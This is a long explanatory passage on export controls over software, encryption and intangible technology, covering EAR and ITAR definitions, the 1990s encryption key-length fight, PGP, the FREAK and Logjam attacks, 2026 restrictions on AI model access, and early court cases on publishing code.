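# Export controls on software, encryption and intangible technology transfer

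## How export controls work, and what changes when the item can be copied

Export controls are laws that require a state's permission before certain goods, software, information or services go to foreign countries or foreign users. Governments use them to keep rivals from getting weapons and dual-use items, which are civil products with military uses. In the United States, most controls fall under two sets of regulations. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and most other commercial goods. The Treasury runs sanctions, which Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, distinguishes from both because they depend more on the parties to a deal than on the item sold.

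Export controls developed around physical goods. A drawing, a computer program or the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that make it work) can cross a border as a file, while the sender keeps the original. Governments have applied much the same legal mechanisms to both goods and files.

### A machine tool goes abroad

Suppose a firm in Ohio builds five-axis, computer-controlled milling machines, and a foreign buyer wants one to cut turbine blades. The machine could also cut missile parts.

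The firm has to know which agency controls its item. Part 734 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, excludes anything that the State Department exclusively controls from Commerce's rules. A civil milling machine falls under Commerce's rules. Items sometimes move from one agency to the other. In July 2026, BIS released a rule to complete the transfer of certain firearm sound suppressors from the ITAR to the EAR, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

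The firm then looks for its machine on the Commerce Control List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, the list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion, each with five lettered groups: equipment (A), production and test equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). Milling machines come under category 2, materials processing, and group B, which is why the entry's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 2B001, begins with 2B. Whether a particular machine meets the entry depends largely on precision, measured by how closely an axis returns to the same point when it approaches from the same side. A less precise machine may not meet any entry, in which case exporters label it EAR99, meaning that it is subject to the EAR but not on the list.

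Whether a listed item needs a licence depends largely on its destination. A 2B001 machine generally needs none for Canada but does need one for China. A licence permits a specific transaction with a named buyer and a stated use, often with conditions. BIS judges applications under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. Miller & Chevalier report that in January 2026 BIS moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters who meet criteria on security, testing and production. A licence exception is a standing permission that lets exporters send a shipment without applying, once they have checked that it meets the written conditions. Some crop-spraying drones, for example, have qualified for the Strategic Trade Authorization exception since January 2026.

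End-use and end-user controls can cover a machine that is on no control list. An EAR99 lathe needs a licence if the exporter knows that it is going to a missile programme, or if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations to which exports of some or all items need a licence. BIS added 143 names to that list in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. End-user controls are vulnerable to listed buyers that use another name. The design-software company Cadence sold to a Chinese customer called Central South CAD Center, which BIS described as an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" this. Cadence pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

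BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule, by sending it an is-informed letter that specifies which transactions now need a licence. Part 734 contains a version of this power for foreign-made items, under which officials may give the notice orally if a signed written notice follows within two working days. A competitor that has not received a letter can keep shipping under the published rules.

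Once the firm has its licence, the machine's journey leaves evidence at every stage. The exporter files the shipment data through the Automated Export System, which sends them to US Customs and Border Protection, whose officers can hold and open the crate. The machine has a serial number and goes to one consignee. After delivery, BIS can conduct a post-shipment verification, a visit to check whether the machine is where the licence says it should be. A later sale within the same country counts as an in-country transfer, and a shipment to another country counts as a reexport, so either may need new permission. The seller can also refuse to provide spare parts and service, without which the machine gradually loses precision.

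### The same tool as a set of drawings

Now suppose the firm e-mails the complete production drawings to the same buyer. The drawings belong to group E of category 2, and the EAR definition of export covers transmission out of the country "in any manner". Legally, little changes and the firm may need a licence as it did for the machine, but most of the checks are gone in practice.

No customs officer sees an e-mail, and the Foreign Trade Regulations exclude electronic transmissions from the export filing. The file has no serial number to distinguish the licensed copy from later ones. The buyer can forward it to other firms. Each forwarding may be a reexport or an in-country transfer that needs permission, but no goods leave the buyer's premises and nothing is missing from the Ohio firm's stock. An inspector can confirm that the machine is still on the factory floor, but finding the drawings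 on the buyer's server doesn't show whether there are other copies. If relations sour, BIS can revoke the licence, but the buyer will still have the file.

The remaining safeguards depend mostly on the exporter's customer checks, e-mail logs, records, and willingness to report its own mistakes. For some controlled technology, the exporter must also obtain a written assurance from the recipient about what it will do with the technology.

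Under the foreign direct product rule, a machine built abroad from US drawings can also be subject to the EAR. The national security version of the rule applies if the drawings were of a kind that requires a written assurance, the machine is under national security controls, and its destination is in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. BIS then has a physical object to look for again, though one made in a foreign factory. BIS can enforce the rule. In June 2026 it imposed a civil penalty of about $36 million on Bosch over products that two German subsidiaries had made with US-derived equipment for Huawei or its affiliates, but Miller & Chevalier note that Bosch had disclosed the matter voluntarily.

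Drawings also have limits as a means of transfer. The EAR defines "build-to-print technology" as production information that lets an already capable workshop make or repair an item without the provider's help or disclosure of the design method. Such a workshop could reproduce the Ohio machine from its drawings without learning how to design the next model.

### What the regulations mean by their terms

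In the EAR, "export" mainly means either shipping or transmitting something out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second is called a "deemed export", and the regulations treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed export rule covers source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read, but not object code, the form that a machine runs.

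Under the EAR, "technology" is the information someone needs to develop, make or use an item, or to install, operate, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish it. It can take any form, including conversation and what a visitor learns by looking. "Software" is a collection of one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, and it has its own group on the control list. The ITAR instead use the term "technical data", which the eCFR's *Technical data* defines to include information required for the design, manufacture, operation, repair or modification of defense articles, certain classified information, and information under an invention secrecy order. The term also covers software directly related to defense articles, so the ITAR combine the EAR's two categories into one. The definition excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

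"Release" is the act by which controlled information reaches someone. Under the EAR, it happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing. If a visitor walks past a milling machine but learns nothing about how to build it, no release has occurred. Anyone who uses a password or decryption key to cause a release needs the same permission that exporting the underlying technology would require.

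The definition of release in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) was wider and included applying personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States to situations abroad. BIS removed this when it rewrote the definitions in the Federal Register (2016), partly to bring them closer to the ITAR's. An engineer's work abroad can still need a licence under the separate controls on the activities of US persons.

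For those controls, a "US person" is a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee; a company organised under US law, including its foreign branches; or anyone in the United States. A foreign student in Boston is therefore a US person under the rules on supporting foreign weapons programmes, even though the same student is a foreign person when a colleague explains controlled technology to them. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for its researchers, warns that the term's meaning depends on which regulations apply.

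Unclassified technology or software is "published", and no longer subject to the EAR, once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Making it available in a public library, at an open conference or on an unrestricted website counts, as does submitting it to a journal with the intention of publication. Results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish are also outside the EAR. However, BIS still controls some encryption software and ready-to-run files for making firearms after they are published. The ITAR likewise do not control information in the public domain, according to the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*.

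Under the exclusion, the Ohio firm could take its drawings outside the EAR by posting them for the whole world, even though it needs a licence to e-mail them to a single buyer in China. Firms normally keep such drawings secret for commercial reasons, but that restraint is absent when a developer has reasons to publish, as with open-source software.

### How know-how came under control

Peacetime export controls have covered information from the start. The Export Control Act of 1949 let the president restrict exports of articles, materials and supplies, including technical data. The ITAR followed in 1954, at first under the Mutual Security Act, according to an appendix by the National Academies. Their legal basis is now the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Congress replaced the 1949 act with Export Administration Acts in 1969 and 1979. The 1979 act lapsed more than once, and presidents used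 emergency powers to keep the EAR in force until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is now the legal basis for the EAR.

For the first quarter-century, officials nevertheless focused mostly on products. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) argued for changing that. The report from this Pentagon advisory body is usually called the Bucy report, after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, and all four concluded that control of design and manufacturing know-how was vital to the American lead and that everything else was secondary.

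The task force reasoned that a country gains more from learning to design and make a product than from buying it, because it can then make more, improve on it, and build other skills on the same base. It also called the release of know-how "an irreversible decision." It therefore wanted strict control of three kinds of export: arrays of design and manufacturing know-how, "keystone" equipment that completes a production line, and products that come with sophisticated operating or maintenance instruction. In exchange, it would have freed most other products from control so that officials, who received more than two hundred licence requests a day, could study the few that mattered.

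The task force also ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they worked. Turnkey factories, which the supplier builds and hands over ready to run, ranked first, followed by licences with extensive teaching. Trade exhibits ranked last. Engineering documents and technical data ranked seventh and processing equipment sold without know-how eleventh, so the Ohio firm's drawings would have worried the task force more than its machine. Transfers generally worked better the more actively the supplier took part, typically by answering questions over several years. The subcommittees thought reverse engineering rarely revealed how to make a current product.

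The task force had no faith in buyers' promises about how they would use what they bought. An end-use statement might have some value for a finished product, but it could not stop a buyer from applying manufacturing knowledge to weapons. Even for products, the record was poor. American companies that sold large computers to Communist countries sometimes had to keep staff on site and report each month on how the customer used the machine. The task force doubted that sellers enforced these terms rigorously, because they would have to report their own customers, and it warned that nobody could be sure of detecting a diversion.

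The report relies more on expert judgement than on measured cases, and it acknowledges that its ranking is arbitrary. Most subcommittee members came from companies in the industries under study, which stood to gain from freer product sales. This is some reason to be cautious about the members' confidence that products revealed little. Congress wrote the three categories into the Export Administration Act of 1979, but the long lists of controlled products remained.

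The task force believed that know-how was hard to learn and unlikely to leak by accident, because it lay in the detailed experience of organisations. Software does not fit this description well. A program is a finished product, so by the report's test an official should judge it by what it lets the user do. But anyone who has a copy can make full use of the program without being taught, and can make another copy at no cost. The report's point about irreversibility therefore applies to software, even though it is a product.

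### Agreement among exporting states

One country's export controls achieve little if other countries sell the same thing. During the Cold War, the United States coordinated its lists with allies through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which had 17 members when it ended on 31 March 1994. That system already had gaps in its control of know-how. The Defense Science Board found in 1976 that some members' laws let them control products but not data.

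The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. It is a voluntary group of 42 exporting states, including Russia but not China, that agree by consensus on lists of munitions and dual-use items. Each state puts the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Unlike CoCom members, Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's sales. The lists cover software and technology as well as equipment, and in 2006 the members agreed on best practices for intangible transfers. They recommended that governments define oral and electronic transfers in law and specify when a control applies. They also sensibly recommended that licence holders keep records of what they sent, when, and to whom, though this leaves the evidence with the exporter.

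The European Union's definition of export goes further. Under Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use law, export includes sending software or technology outside the EU's customs territory by fax, telephone, e-mail or any other electronic means. It also includes making them available electronically to people outside that territory, and describing technology to them over a voice line. A European firm that gives a customer abroad access to controlled drawings on a server may therefore have exported them before the customer downloads anything. The EAR have similar wording about making files available, but it is in their section on encryption software, not in the general definition of export. The European definition still requires the software or technology to be sent or made available outside the territory, and it has no equivalent of the American deemed export for a conversation within the territory.

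### Four questions for comparing cases

The laws on encryption, technical conversation, rented computers and AI models differ in wording and purpose. Four questions make it possible to compare them.

An export control rule may cover an object, a file, a piece of knowledge, a service or a use. A rule written for one of these often works badly for another, and much of the litigation and lobbying in this field has been about whether a rule suits what it is applied to.

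Someone who buys the drawings gets a copy of them, but someone who sends the Ohio firm a block of metal and gets back a finished blade benefits from the machine without possessing it or the drawings. Remote access to a computer or a hosted AI model is similar to the second case.

A customs officer may be able to see a breach when the item is shipped in a crate, but perhaps only the sender and recipient can when it is sent by e-mail. A company that runs a service on its own computers can see its customers' accounts and activity, although a customer may lie about its identity, as Cadence's customer did.

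A service provider can withdraw access within minutes by closing an account, and a toolmaker can stop sending parts. Neither step removes what the customer has already made or learned. Withdrawing a file that the customer holds depends on the customer agreeing to delete it and on some way of knowing that no other copy exists.

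## Encryption products in the 1990s: key-length limits and why they were dropped

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a string of bits, can read it. Until the 1970s, governments bought most of the world's encryption equipment. By the 1990s, programmers were building encryption into e-mail programs and web browsers, but the US State Department still licensed most of it as a munition. For much of that decade, how easily a company could export an encryption product depended mainly on its key length.

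### A civil product on the munitions list

After the Second World War, the State Department classified all cryptography as munitions, regardless of strength or purpose. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, accept that this made sense at first, because it had almost no civilian uses. Whitfield Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. When he and Susan Landau wrote their history, both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from freer exports.

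The category became a problem once businesses wanted encryption. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM cipher with a 56-bit key, for its own sensitive but unclassified data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints on cryptographic research, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency. Diffie and Landau argue that officials, unable to control what academics published, then relied on export licensing to control what companies sold.

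A munitions licence took weeks or months to get and had to name the final customer, but manufacturers that sold through resellers often didn't know who that was. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001), the Arms Export Control Act did not require officials to consider whether the buyer could get the same product elsewhere, and it barred courts from reviewing the decision to list an item. The State Department made exceptions in the early 1990s, transferring nine types of encryption product, including smart cards, to Commerce Department control and allowing exports of some DES software to financial institutions and US-controlled subsidiaries.

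The export rules affected Americans too, although no law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States. The typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A separate domestic version cost money, had to work with the foreign one, and showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold the weaker export version to everyone. Netscape did make two versions of its browser, one with 40-bit and one with 128-bit encryption, but as a Packt book points out, the browser was a free download, so Netscape could not realistically keep the 128-bit version inside the country.

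The 40-bit figure came from a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. Products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits would get streamlined approval. The State Department generally allowed commercial exports at that length.

### How long it took to search the keys

A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries them one by one. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys (2^40) and about 72 quadrillion 56-bit keys (2^56), which is 65,536 times as many. On average, the attacker finds the right key after trying half of them.

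Researchers showed publicly how long it took to find a 40-bit key by trying possible keys. In August 1995, Damien Doligez of the French institute INRIA took eight days to break a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. He used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, and tried slightly more than half the keys. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, solved a 40-bit challenge from RSA in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations, which together tried 100 billion keys an hour.

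The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, then built a machine solely to break DES. It cost less than $250,000 and tried about 90 billion keys a second. In July 1998 it found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys.

Applying each speed to both key lengths gives these times for a complete search:

| Search | All 40-bit keys | All 56-bit keys |
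|---|---|---|
| Doligez, 1995 | about 15 days | about 2,700 years |
| Goldberg, 1997 | about 11 hours | about 82 years |
| EFF machine, 1998 | about 12 seconds | about 9 days |

These comparisons are rough because the three attacks were on different ciphers, and some ciphers take more work per key. At the EFF machine's speed, searching all 128-bit keys would take about 10^20 years.

Diffie and Landau write that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Doligez's result suggests that this estimate is too low. At the pace of his workstations, one machine in 1995 would have needed about five years to try every key. But a company's rivals could use more than one machine, and personnel records or product plans have to stay secret for years.

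The NSA had reason to dislike even 40-bit encryption. An interception system has to select messages to record within a fraction of a second, which it cannot do if it has to decrypt them first. Even the EFF machine, averaging six seconds per key, could have decrypted only about 14,000 messages a day. Diffie and Landau conclude that weak encryption on a few percent of the world's traffic would have seriously obstructed signals intelligence. The 40-bit limit was therefore a poor compromise for both sides, but intelligence agencies could tolerate it while few people encrypted anything.

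### Key recovery and the retreat from it

The government wanted to allow longer keys and still be able to read messages. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, a system with an 80-bit cipher and a trap door for government access. Federal agencies would hold each key in separate parts. Clipper became a federal standard, but hardly anyone adopted it. The security researcher Matt Blaze found a vulnerability in its chip, as the podcast Darknet Diaries recounts.

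Key recovery applied a similar idea to commercial products. A third party would keep a spare key, which police could obtain to read stored data or live messages without the user's knowledge. Businesses had some use for spare keys, since employees lose theirs, but objected to the government deciding who could hold them.

In October 1996 the administration made key recovery a condition of easier exports. It moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department and let companies export products of any key length if they had key recovery. For two years, companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they agreed to develop a recovery system in that time. Dorothy Denning's *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* gives the new classification numbers: 5A002 for equipment, 5D002 for software and 5E002 for technology.

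The move to Commerce changed less than industry had hoped. Officials still did not have to consider foreign availability, the Justice Department gained a vote on export decisions, and State Department staff moved to Commerce to do the licensing.

The administration dropped the key recovery requirement before its two-year window ended. In September 1998, two months after the EFF machine broke DES, it agreed to let companies export 56-bit products after a one-time review, without promising to develop key recovery. It also allowed longer keys for some customers, including insurance companies, medical users and foreign subsidiaries of US companies. By then, 56 bits no longer satisfied buyers. Diffie and Landau note that many users wanted 128-bit keys, which seemed to cost no more to build or run.

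The administration had more success abroad, at least formally. In December 1998, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control mass-market encryption above 64 bits. Their earlier rule had exempted all mass-market software. Each member still decided for itself how to apply the agreement.

In January 2000, the Commerce Department issued rules that let companies export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review. Retail products could go to almost any buyer outside seven countries the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. If the government did not respond to a retail submission within 30 days, the company could ship. Products for communications infrastructure did not count as retail, and selling them to a foreign government generally still required a licence. The department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the remaining policy as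 review before sale, reporting after export, and licensing of strong encryption for foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern". The administration had largely stopped using key length as a test but kept control over sales to the customers that mattered most to the NSA.

### Pretty Good Privacy

In 1991, Philip Zimmermann released his program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypts e-mail with keys far longer than the rules allowed. He gave it away, so he did not need an export deal. According to an unsigned history on phreak-fm (2026), he worked on it without funding between consulting jobs, and that June he gave it to a few friends, who put it on computer bulletin boards. PGP was running in Europe, Asia and South America within weeks, according to the same history. That timing is hard to verify, but the program certainly spread abroad while it was still classified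 as a munition.

A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. The case may have been too hard to prove, since the government would have had to connect him with an export that others could have made from any bulletin board. Diffie and Landau suggest another possible reason, which is that MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book.

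The book was published in 1995 and ran to some 900 pages, according to *Holding Fable embargo as mirror* (2026), an opinion column in The New Indian Express. MIT Press set the code in a typeface that scanners could easily read, so a foreign reader could turn the pages back into a working program. The government never challenged the implied claim that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the book, but officials maintained that they could require an export license for the same code in electronic form.

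In 1997, Zimmermann's company used the distinction to export a new version, PGP 5.0. It printed the source code in a set of books and sent them to Europe, where volunteers organised by Ståle Schumacher in Norway scanned the pages, corrected the errors and released an international edition online. The work was slow and tedious, but a few dozen people had to do it only once, and everyone else could then download the result from a server outside the United States.

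The rule treated the same information differently depending on the medium that carried it. Phil Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger challenged that distinction in court. Companies such as Netscape were less free to exploit it because they had customers, regular product releases and valuable government relations to protect.

### Counting foreign products

Industry's main argument was that foreign customers could buy from someone else. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) tested this in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* by counting foreign products. They updated a database that some of them had kept since 1993, using appeals on newsgroups and mailing lists, trade magazines, buyers' guides and web searches. They found 805 hardware or software products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had the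 most, followed by Germany and Canada.

At least 167 of the 805 products used ciphers stronger than DES, such as Triple DES or the Swiss-developed IDEA. The team's laboratory had also bought and downloaded foreign products over the years. It found good and bad products among both the foreign and the American ones, and judged the two groups comparable on average.

The survey's results warrant some caution. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold security software. The count also does not measure how many people used each product. Some of the growth came from better searching. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because the team discovered a company there that sold five products. The survey also could not show how many foreign products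 would have existed without the US controls, which had given foreign makers a market opportunity.

A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that US software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed. Customers could not easily tell, so they sometimes chose a foreign product because of its label. The two agencies also acknowledged that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general-purpose software.

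The German company Brokat is the clearest case of American companies losing a market because of the export limits. German banks could not get strong encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, so Brokat supplied it. According to a 1998 report by a Commerce Department advisory subcommittee, Brokat had grown to 250 employees in about four years and held half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, and the rest came from banking and commerce software that its customers might otherwise have bought from American companies.

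Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), when officials were considering mandatory back doors. They gathered about 600 products by asking readers of Bruce Schneier's blog and newsletter for entries, then added more from app stores, the code-sharing site GitHub and online comparison lists. They found 865 products: 546 foreign, 304 American and 15 with no identifiable country. About a third of the foreign products were open source. The foreign total was lower than the 805 counted in 1999, but both teams regarded their figures as minimums and very few of the 1999 products appeared in the later list, so the fall does not mean that encryption had become scarcer.

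The 1999 survey showed that a determined foreign buyer had plenty of choice, but most people who used a browser were not shopping for encryption. Schneier and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that the survey showed the controls "did nothing to reduce" worldwide availability.

### Why the administration gave way

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for an independent review. Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, led the panel of sixteen experts, many of them former officials. Thirteen members received security clearances, so the government could not easily dismiss the findings by saying the panel had not seen the secret evidence. In 1996 the panel concluded that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that the government make DES products easy to export and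 progressively relax the controls without abolishing them. The administration's key-recovery plan came out a few months later.

Pressure from Congress was harder to ignore. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls, the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, passed all five House committees with jurisdiction, though two rewrote it to be much more restrictive. The administration announced its own relaxation of the controls before the full House could vote. By changing the regulations itself, it kept the power to change them again. Diffie and Landau add that Vice President Al Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley.

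Allies were also moving away from the US position. In the late 1990s, European politicians learned about ECHELON, an interception network run by the United States and other English-speaking countries. Many suspected it was used for commercial spying, and strong encryption was the obvious protection. In June 2000, the European Union agreed to end controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, and the United States matched the change within weeks.

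Meanwhile, technology had made the rules harder to apply. Foreign programmers could add encryption to an open-source operating system that had left the United States without it, and no single manufacturer was responsible for the result. The US military also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies had little reason to make that software secure if they could not export it.

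Bernstein (cr.yp.to blog, 2024) disputes the many accounts that treat the growth of internet commerce as the decisive reason the limits were dropped. He points out that commerce was booming under the controls, with Amazon's revenue rising from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999. His figures refute the idea that online shopping could not grow until the rules changed, but they don't show whether the controls were costly, because American customers could get 128-bit browsers and the government had made special allowances for banks.

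### What the controls achieved

Officials argued that the United States should not help spread a technology that protected hostile states, terrorists and criminals, even if they might find it elsewhere. Their case did not depend on keeping encryption from every adversary. They saw value in delaying its spread and in having most people use whatever weak encryption came with their software.

Diffie and Landau, who opposed export controls on encryption, credit them with holding back the widespread use of cryptography for forty years, at home as well as abroad. The controls worked because a few American companies supplied much of the world's software and needed foreign sales. That need also gave officials leverage. In 1997, a company that wanted to export products with 56-bit keys had to present a plan for key recovery. But officials could not create demand for products with a government back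 door, and they had no such leverage over programmers who had nothing to sell.

The NSA does not publish what it reads, so it is hard to say how much intelligence the policy preserved. The agency's own support for the controls weakened as the debate went on. The administration had defended them in public by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, which led to proposals that suited police with a court order better than an agency that wanted to search foreign traffic in bulk. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

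### Export-grade encryption in 2015

Many servers still accepted the weak ciphers that export rules had made necessary fifteen years after companies could export strong ones. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a cipher from a list. Engineers in the 1990s added export-grade options to that list, with 40-bit keys for the messages and 512-bit public keys for setting up the connection. Public keys need to be much longer than message keys to give the same security.

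In March 2015, researchers from INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between the browser and the server altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug in several major browsers made them accept it even though they had requested stronger encryption. The attacker then factored the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Because many servers used the same key for long periods, the attacker could reuse the result. Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

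Two months later, David Adrian and colleagues described Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). The attack used a similar downgrade against Diffie–Hellman key exchange, another method of setting up a shared key. This flaw was in the protocol itself, so even a browser that followed the standard correctly could be vulnerable. Initially, 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so the researchers could do the hard part of the calculation once, in about a week, and then break individual connections in about a minute.

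Administrators could have switched off the old options years earlier, so the export rules were not the only cause. But without the rules, engineers would have had little reason to design those options. The people exposed in 2015 included Americans, whom the policy was supposed to protect, and attackers no longer needed an intelligence agency's resources.

### The rules that remain

Encryption is still on the Commerce Control List. The entries generally cover products that keep data confidential using symmetric keys longer than 56 bits or RSA public keys longer than 512 bits. The old limits are now the thresholds above which controls apply, although nearly every modern product exceeds them.

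Companies can export most encryption products under License Exception ENC, which excludes only a few heavily embargoed countries. For an ordinary product, the company classifies the product itself and usually lists it in an annual report to BIS. Makers of certain chips, toolkits and products with non-standard cryptography must first submit a classification request and wait 30 days. High-capacity network equipment and some other sensitive products also require a request, along with sales reports twice a year, and may need a licence for government customers outside a group of mostly allied countries. Mass-market products, such as phone apps, have lighter rules.

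The exclusion for published software applies to encryption source code once its publisher has met any notification requirement. Until 2021, publishers had to e-mail the code's web address to BIS and the NSA. Diffie and Landau had complained years earlier that this served little purpose because the agencies presumably watched the web anyway. In March 2021, BIS dropped the notice for code that uses standard cryptography but kept it for non-standard cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. It also ended the annual reporting requirement for most mass-market products.

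### The encryption precedent in 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its AI models, and several commentators cited the 1990s encryption controls as evidence that such restrictions do not work. Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) attributes the failure of the encryption controls to the ease of copying code, and argues that models with downloadable weights are more like encryption than like centrifuges. A column in The New Indian Express concludes that the controls mostly handicapped American firms and did not stop the mathematics from spreading.

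PGP and the foreign surveys show that the government could not keep strong encryption from people who went looking for it. But for years the controls influenced the encryption that everyone else got in ordinary software. Whether the controls failed therefore depends on whether they were meant to stop particular adversaries or to keep most traffic readable.

How easily others can make a substitute also matters. Encryption rested on published mathematics, and one programmer with no budget could write a strong product. A leading AI model takes vast computing power to train, and so far the substitutes are weaker, at least for hacking. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) cite a joint British and American test in July 2026 in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of browser exploit in 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with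 their safeguards off, averaged about 20. They also think the gap is narrowing, which would make AI more comparable to encryption over time.

The comparison between 1990s encryption products and AI models fits least well where users never receive a copy. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the weights of leading American models stay in the United States while customers abroad use them through cloud services, so the provider can still close an account. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, considers it settled in the 1990s that the government can control intangible code, and sees the new difficulty as deciding what counts as an export when a model answers a question.

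Brokat may be the more useful precedent for hosted models, because its success did not depend on anyone copying American software. Its customers bought from it what US rules kept American companies from selling them. Woodward and Rogoyski now advise governments that depend on American models to negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models as a hedge and pool their resources with neighbours.

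## Court cases on publishing code: ciphers and gun files

The government never charged Philip Zimmermann over PGP, so no judge had to decide whether the government could require a licence to publish a program. Phil Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each sued over that question. In 2015 a Texas organisation called Defense Distributed made a similar claim for files that let people make guns at home. All four relied on the First Amendment.

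The judges in these cases disagreed with one another, and they decided less than the common summary, "code is speech", suggests. How widely a ruling applies also depends on the court. A district court's ruling binds no other judge, while a federal court of appeals sets the law for the lower courts in its circuit, which is usually a group of states. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the First Amendment covers computer code.

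### The same code in a book and on a disk

In February 1994, Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed its permission to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for several ciphers. The department answered in less than three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk with the same code. The department classified the disk as a defense article, the legal term for an item on the munitions list. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995.

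Karn argued that treating the book and the disk differently was arbitrary. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey refused to consider this as a challenge to the department's decision, citing the bar on court review in the Arms Export Control Act. Karn argued that the bar covered only the list itself, not each decision about what falls under it. Richey called that reading "strained and unreasonable" and warned that it would let every disappointed exporter sue.

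The act could not block a constitutional claim, so Richey did rule on the First Amendment. He assumed, without deciding, that it covered Karn's source code together with its comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. He then asked why the government wanted to control the disk. Courts usually strike down restrictions imposed because of the ideas in speech, which are called content-based. Restrictions imposed for reasons unrelated to those ideas are content-neutral and face a milder test called intermediate scrutiny.

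Richey took his version of that test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. The restriction must be within the government's powers, further an important interest, and limit speech no more than that interest requires. Richey found the control on the disk content-neutral because officials worried that foreign intelligence targets would use the code to hide their messages, not that readers would learn from it.

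Karn objected that the ciphers were already available abroad, or were so weak that the NSA could break them. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and declined to look into it. Because he would not consider whether the restriction worked, the government had little trouble passing the test.

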